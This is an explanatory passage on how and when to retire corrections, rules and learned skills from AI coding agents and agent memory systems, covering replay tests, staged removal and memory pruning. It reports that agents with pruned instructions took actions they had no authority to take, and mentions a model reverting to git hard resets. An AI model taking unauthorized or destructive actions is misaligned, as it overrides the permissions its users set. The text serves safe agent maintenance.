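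Expiry dates are easy to automate. When GitHub (2026) introduced a memory feature for its coding assistant Copilot in January, every memory expired after 28 days. According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot deletes only entries that have gone unused for 28 days, and using an entry may restart that period. Copilot also checks a stored fact against the code it cites before relying on it. This approach suits facts about a codebase, which go out of date and which Copilot can learn again. It would be a bad way to retire a safety rule, because the rule could expire before it is next needed. If a situation arises four times a year at random, there is a 74% chance that it won't arise in a given 28 days.

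Counting the times the agent could have repeated the mistake but didn't measures its exposure, but the count supports retiring the correction only if the correction was switched off at those times. With four opportunities a year, even the 23 trials needed for a $2 loss would take almost six years. A single count also becomes unreliable when the mix of tasks changes, and counting each type of task separately takes even longer.

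Re-testing is the most practical rule for rare mistakes because it doesn't depend on how often the trigger arises. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests recording the model version that made each correction necessary, storing the task that triggers the mistake, and rerunning that task without the correction after every upgrade. The re-test has to use the model currently in use, because in *Beyond Gain*, 37% of skills were unnecessary for at least one of the four models but still necessary for another. Wang, Yao and colleagues also found that running three different tasks once each gave wrong verdicts 11.4% of the time, compared with 16.1% for running one task three times.

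Ordinary test tasks aren't enough to show that a correction can be retired. In *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) removed more than 94% of the clauses in agents' instructions because they looked redundant on the tasks the agents were supposed to do. The agents could still do those tasks, but in all 12 sets of instructions, the shortened version led to actions that the agent had no authority to take. The ordinary tasks had never triggered the clauses about permission and consent. Zhan and colleagues therefore also require that a shortened version lead to no unauthorized actions in situations designed to provoke them.

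Staged removal means switching the correction off in a few sessions first and watching whether the mistake returns. If the owner switches it off in 10% of sessions and the agent has 20 opportunities a week to make the mistake, two of them will occur without the correction, so 23 trials will take about 12 weeks. With only four opportunities a year, one will occur without the correction every two and a half years. Staged removal is therefore a poor substitute for a replay test, though it is a useful precaution after one.

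Removing corrections one at a time is also safer. An engineering post by Anthropic describes simplifying the software around a coding agent, on the principle that each part reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone. A drastic cut made the results worse and made it hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. After the move to Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the agent no longer needed its work divided into short stages, but a separate planning step was still useful.

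Testing corrections one at a time can mislead when two of them guard against the same mistake. The git owner has both a written rule and a hook, and removing either one might do no harm while the other remains. Chakrabarti points out that a complete test would have to try every combination, or about 550 billion for the 39 instructions in a typical file. A precaution that needs far fewer tests is to delete one correction and leave it out while testing the next.

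### How agent memory systems prune lessons

An agent that writes its own lessons needs an automatic way to remove them. The simplest is to delete lessons that go unused. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) deletes a skill when the agent hasn't selected it for five rounds in a row. A skill that is useful in one round out of ten has a 59% chance of going unselected in the next five rounds.

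Other systems track how often the agent succeeds when it uses a lesson, and wait for a minimum number of uses before judging the lesson. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) also tolerates more errors from skills that have been in the library longer. In *SkillForge* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026), skills move from trial to active to stable as successes accumulate, but 57.2% of the skills the system eventually retired had once been stable. The model was in training throughout, so skills that helped early may have become a hindrance. Every skill the agent loads for a task also gets the same credit or blame for the result, so some skills may have been retired because they were used on harder tasks.

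The number of past runs that support a lesson can be just as misleading. Jayaram and colleagues' system records how many separate lessons it merged into each guideline. One widely supported guideline was to keep requesting pages until one came back with fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed that the limit was 20, but the default was 5. When it received five items, it concluded that it had reached the last page, missed the rest, and failed a task that it had solved without any guidelines. Someone then rewrote the guideline by hand so that the agent would set the limit itself and continue until a page was empty, and the agent solved the task again.

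Lessons with little support can be valuable. Of DeepSeek-V3.2's 191 guidelines, 144 were each based on a single lesson. The full set raised the model's success rate by 9.5 percentage points, while a summary of 12 general rules raised it by 2.9. A correction for a rare mistake will usually have little support, so a system that keeps only well-supported lessons will tend to delete it.

Agents are also bad at noticing that a rule has stopped applying. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), three models worked in a simulated business system after one of its automatic rules had been removed. All three changed the fields that used to trigger the rule, one of them eight times, and the results showed no effect, but none removed the rule from its notes. The software prompted them to explain unexpected results but not to check whether expected results were missing.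 A memory system that retires lessons has to check explicitly whether the results each lesson predicts still occur.

Any of these methods can be wrong, so it helps if retirement is reversible. *SkillCycle* (2026) deactivated one rule after an agent succeeded 15 times without it and nine times with it, but archived its text. If both versions had the same number of runs, a difference that large could arise by chance up to 15% of the time. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the agent learn a retired skill again if the failures return, but permanently excludes skills that did harm. *Selm* (2026) keeps all retired skills out of retrieval and provides no way to restore them under the same name.

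The archive should hold the text of each correction, the reason for it, the model that made the mistake and the replay that triggers the mistake. If the git owner retires the written rule and a later model starts using hard resets again, the owner can restore the rule in a minute and test it with the replay.
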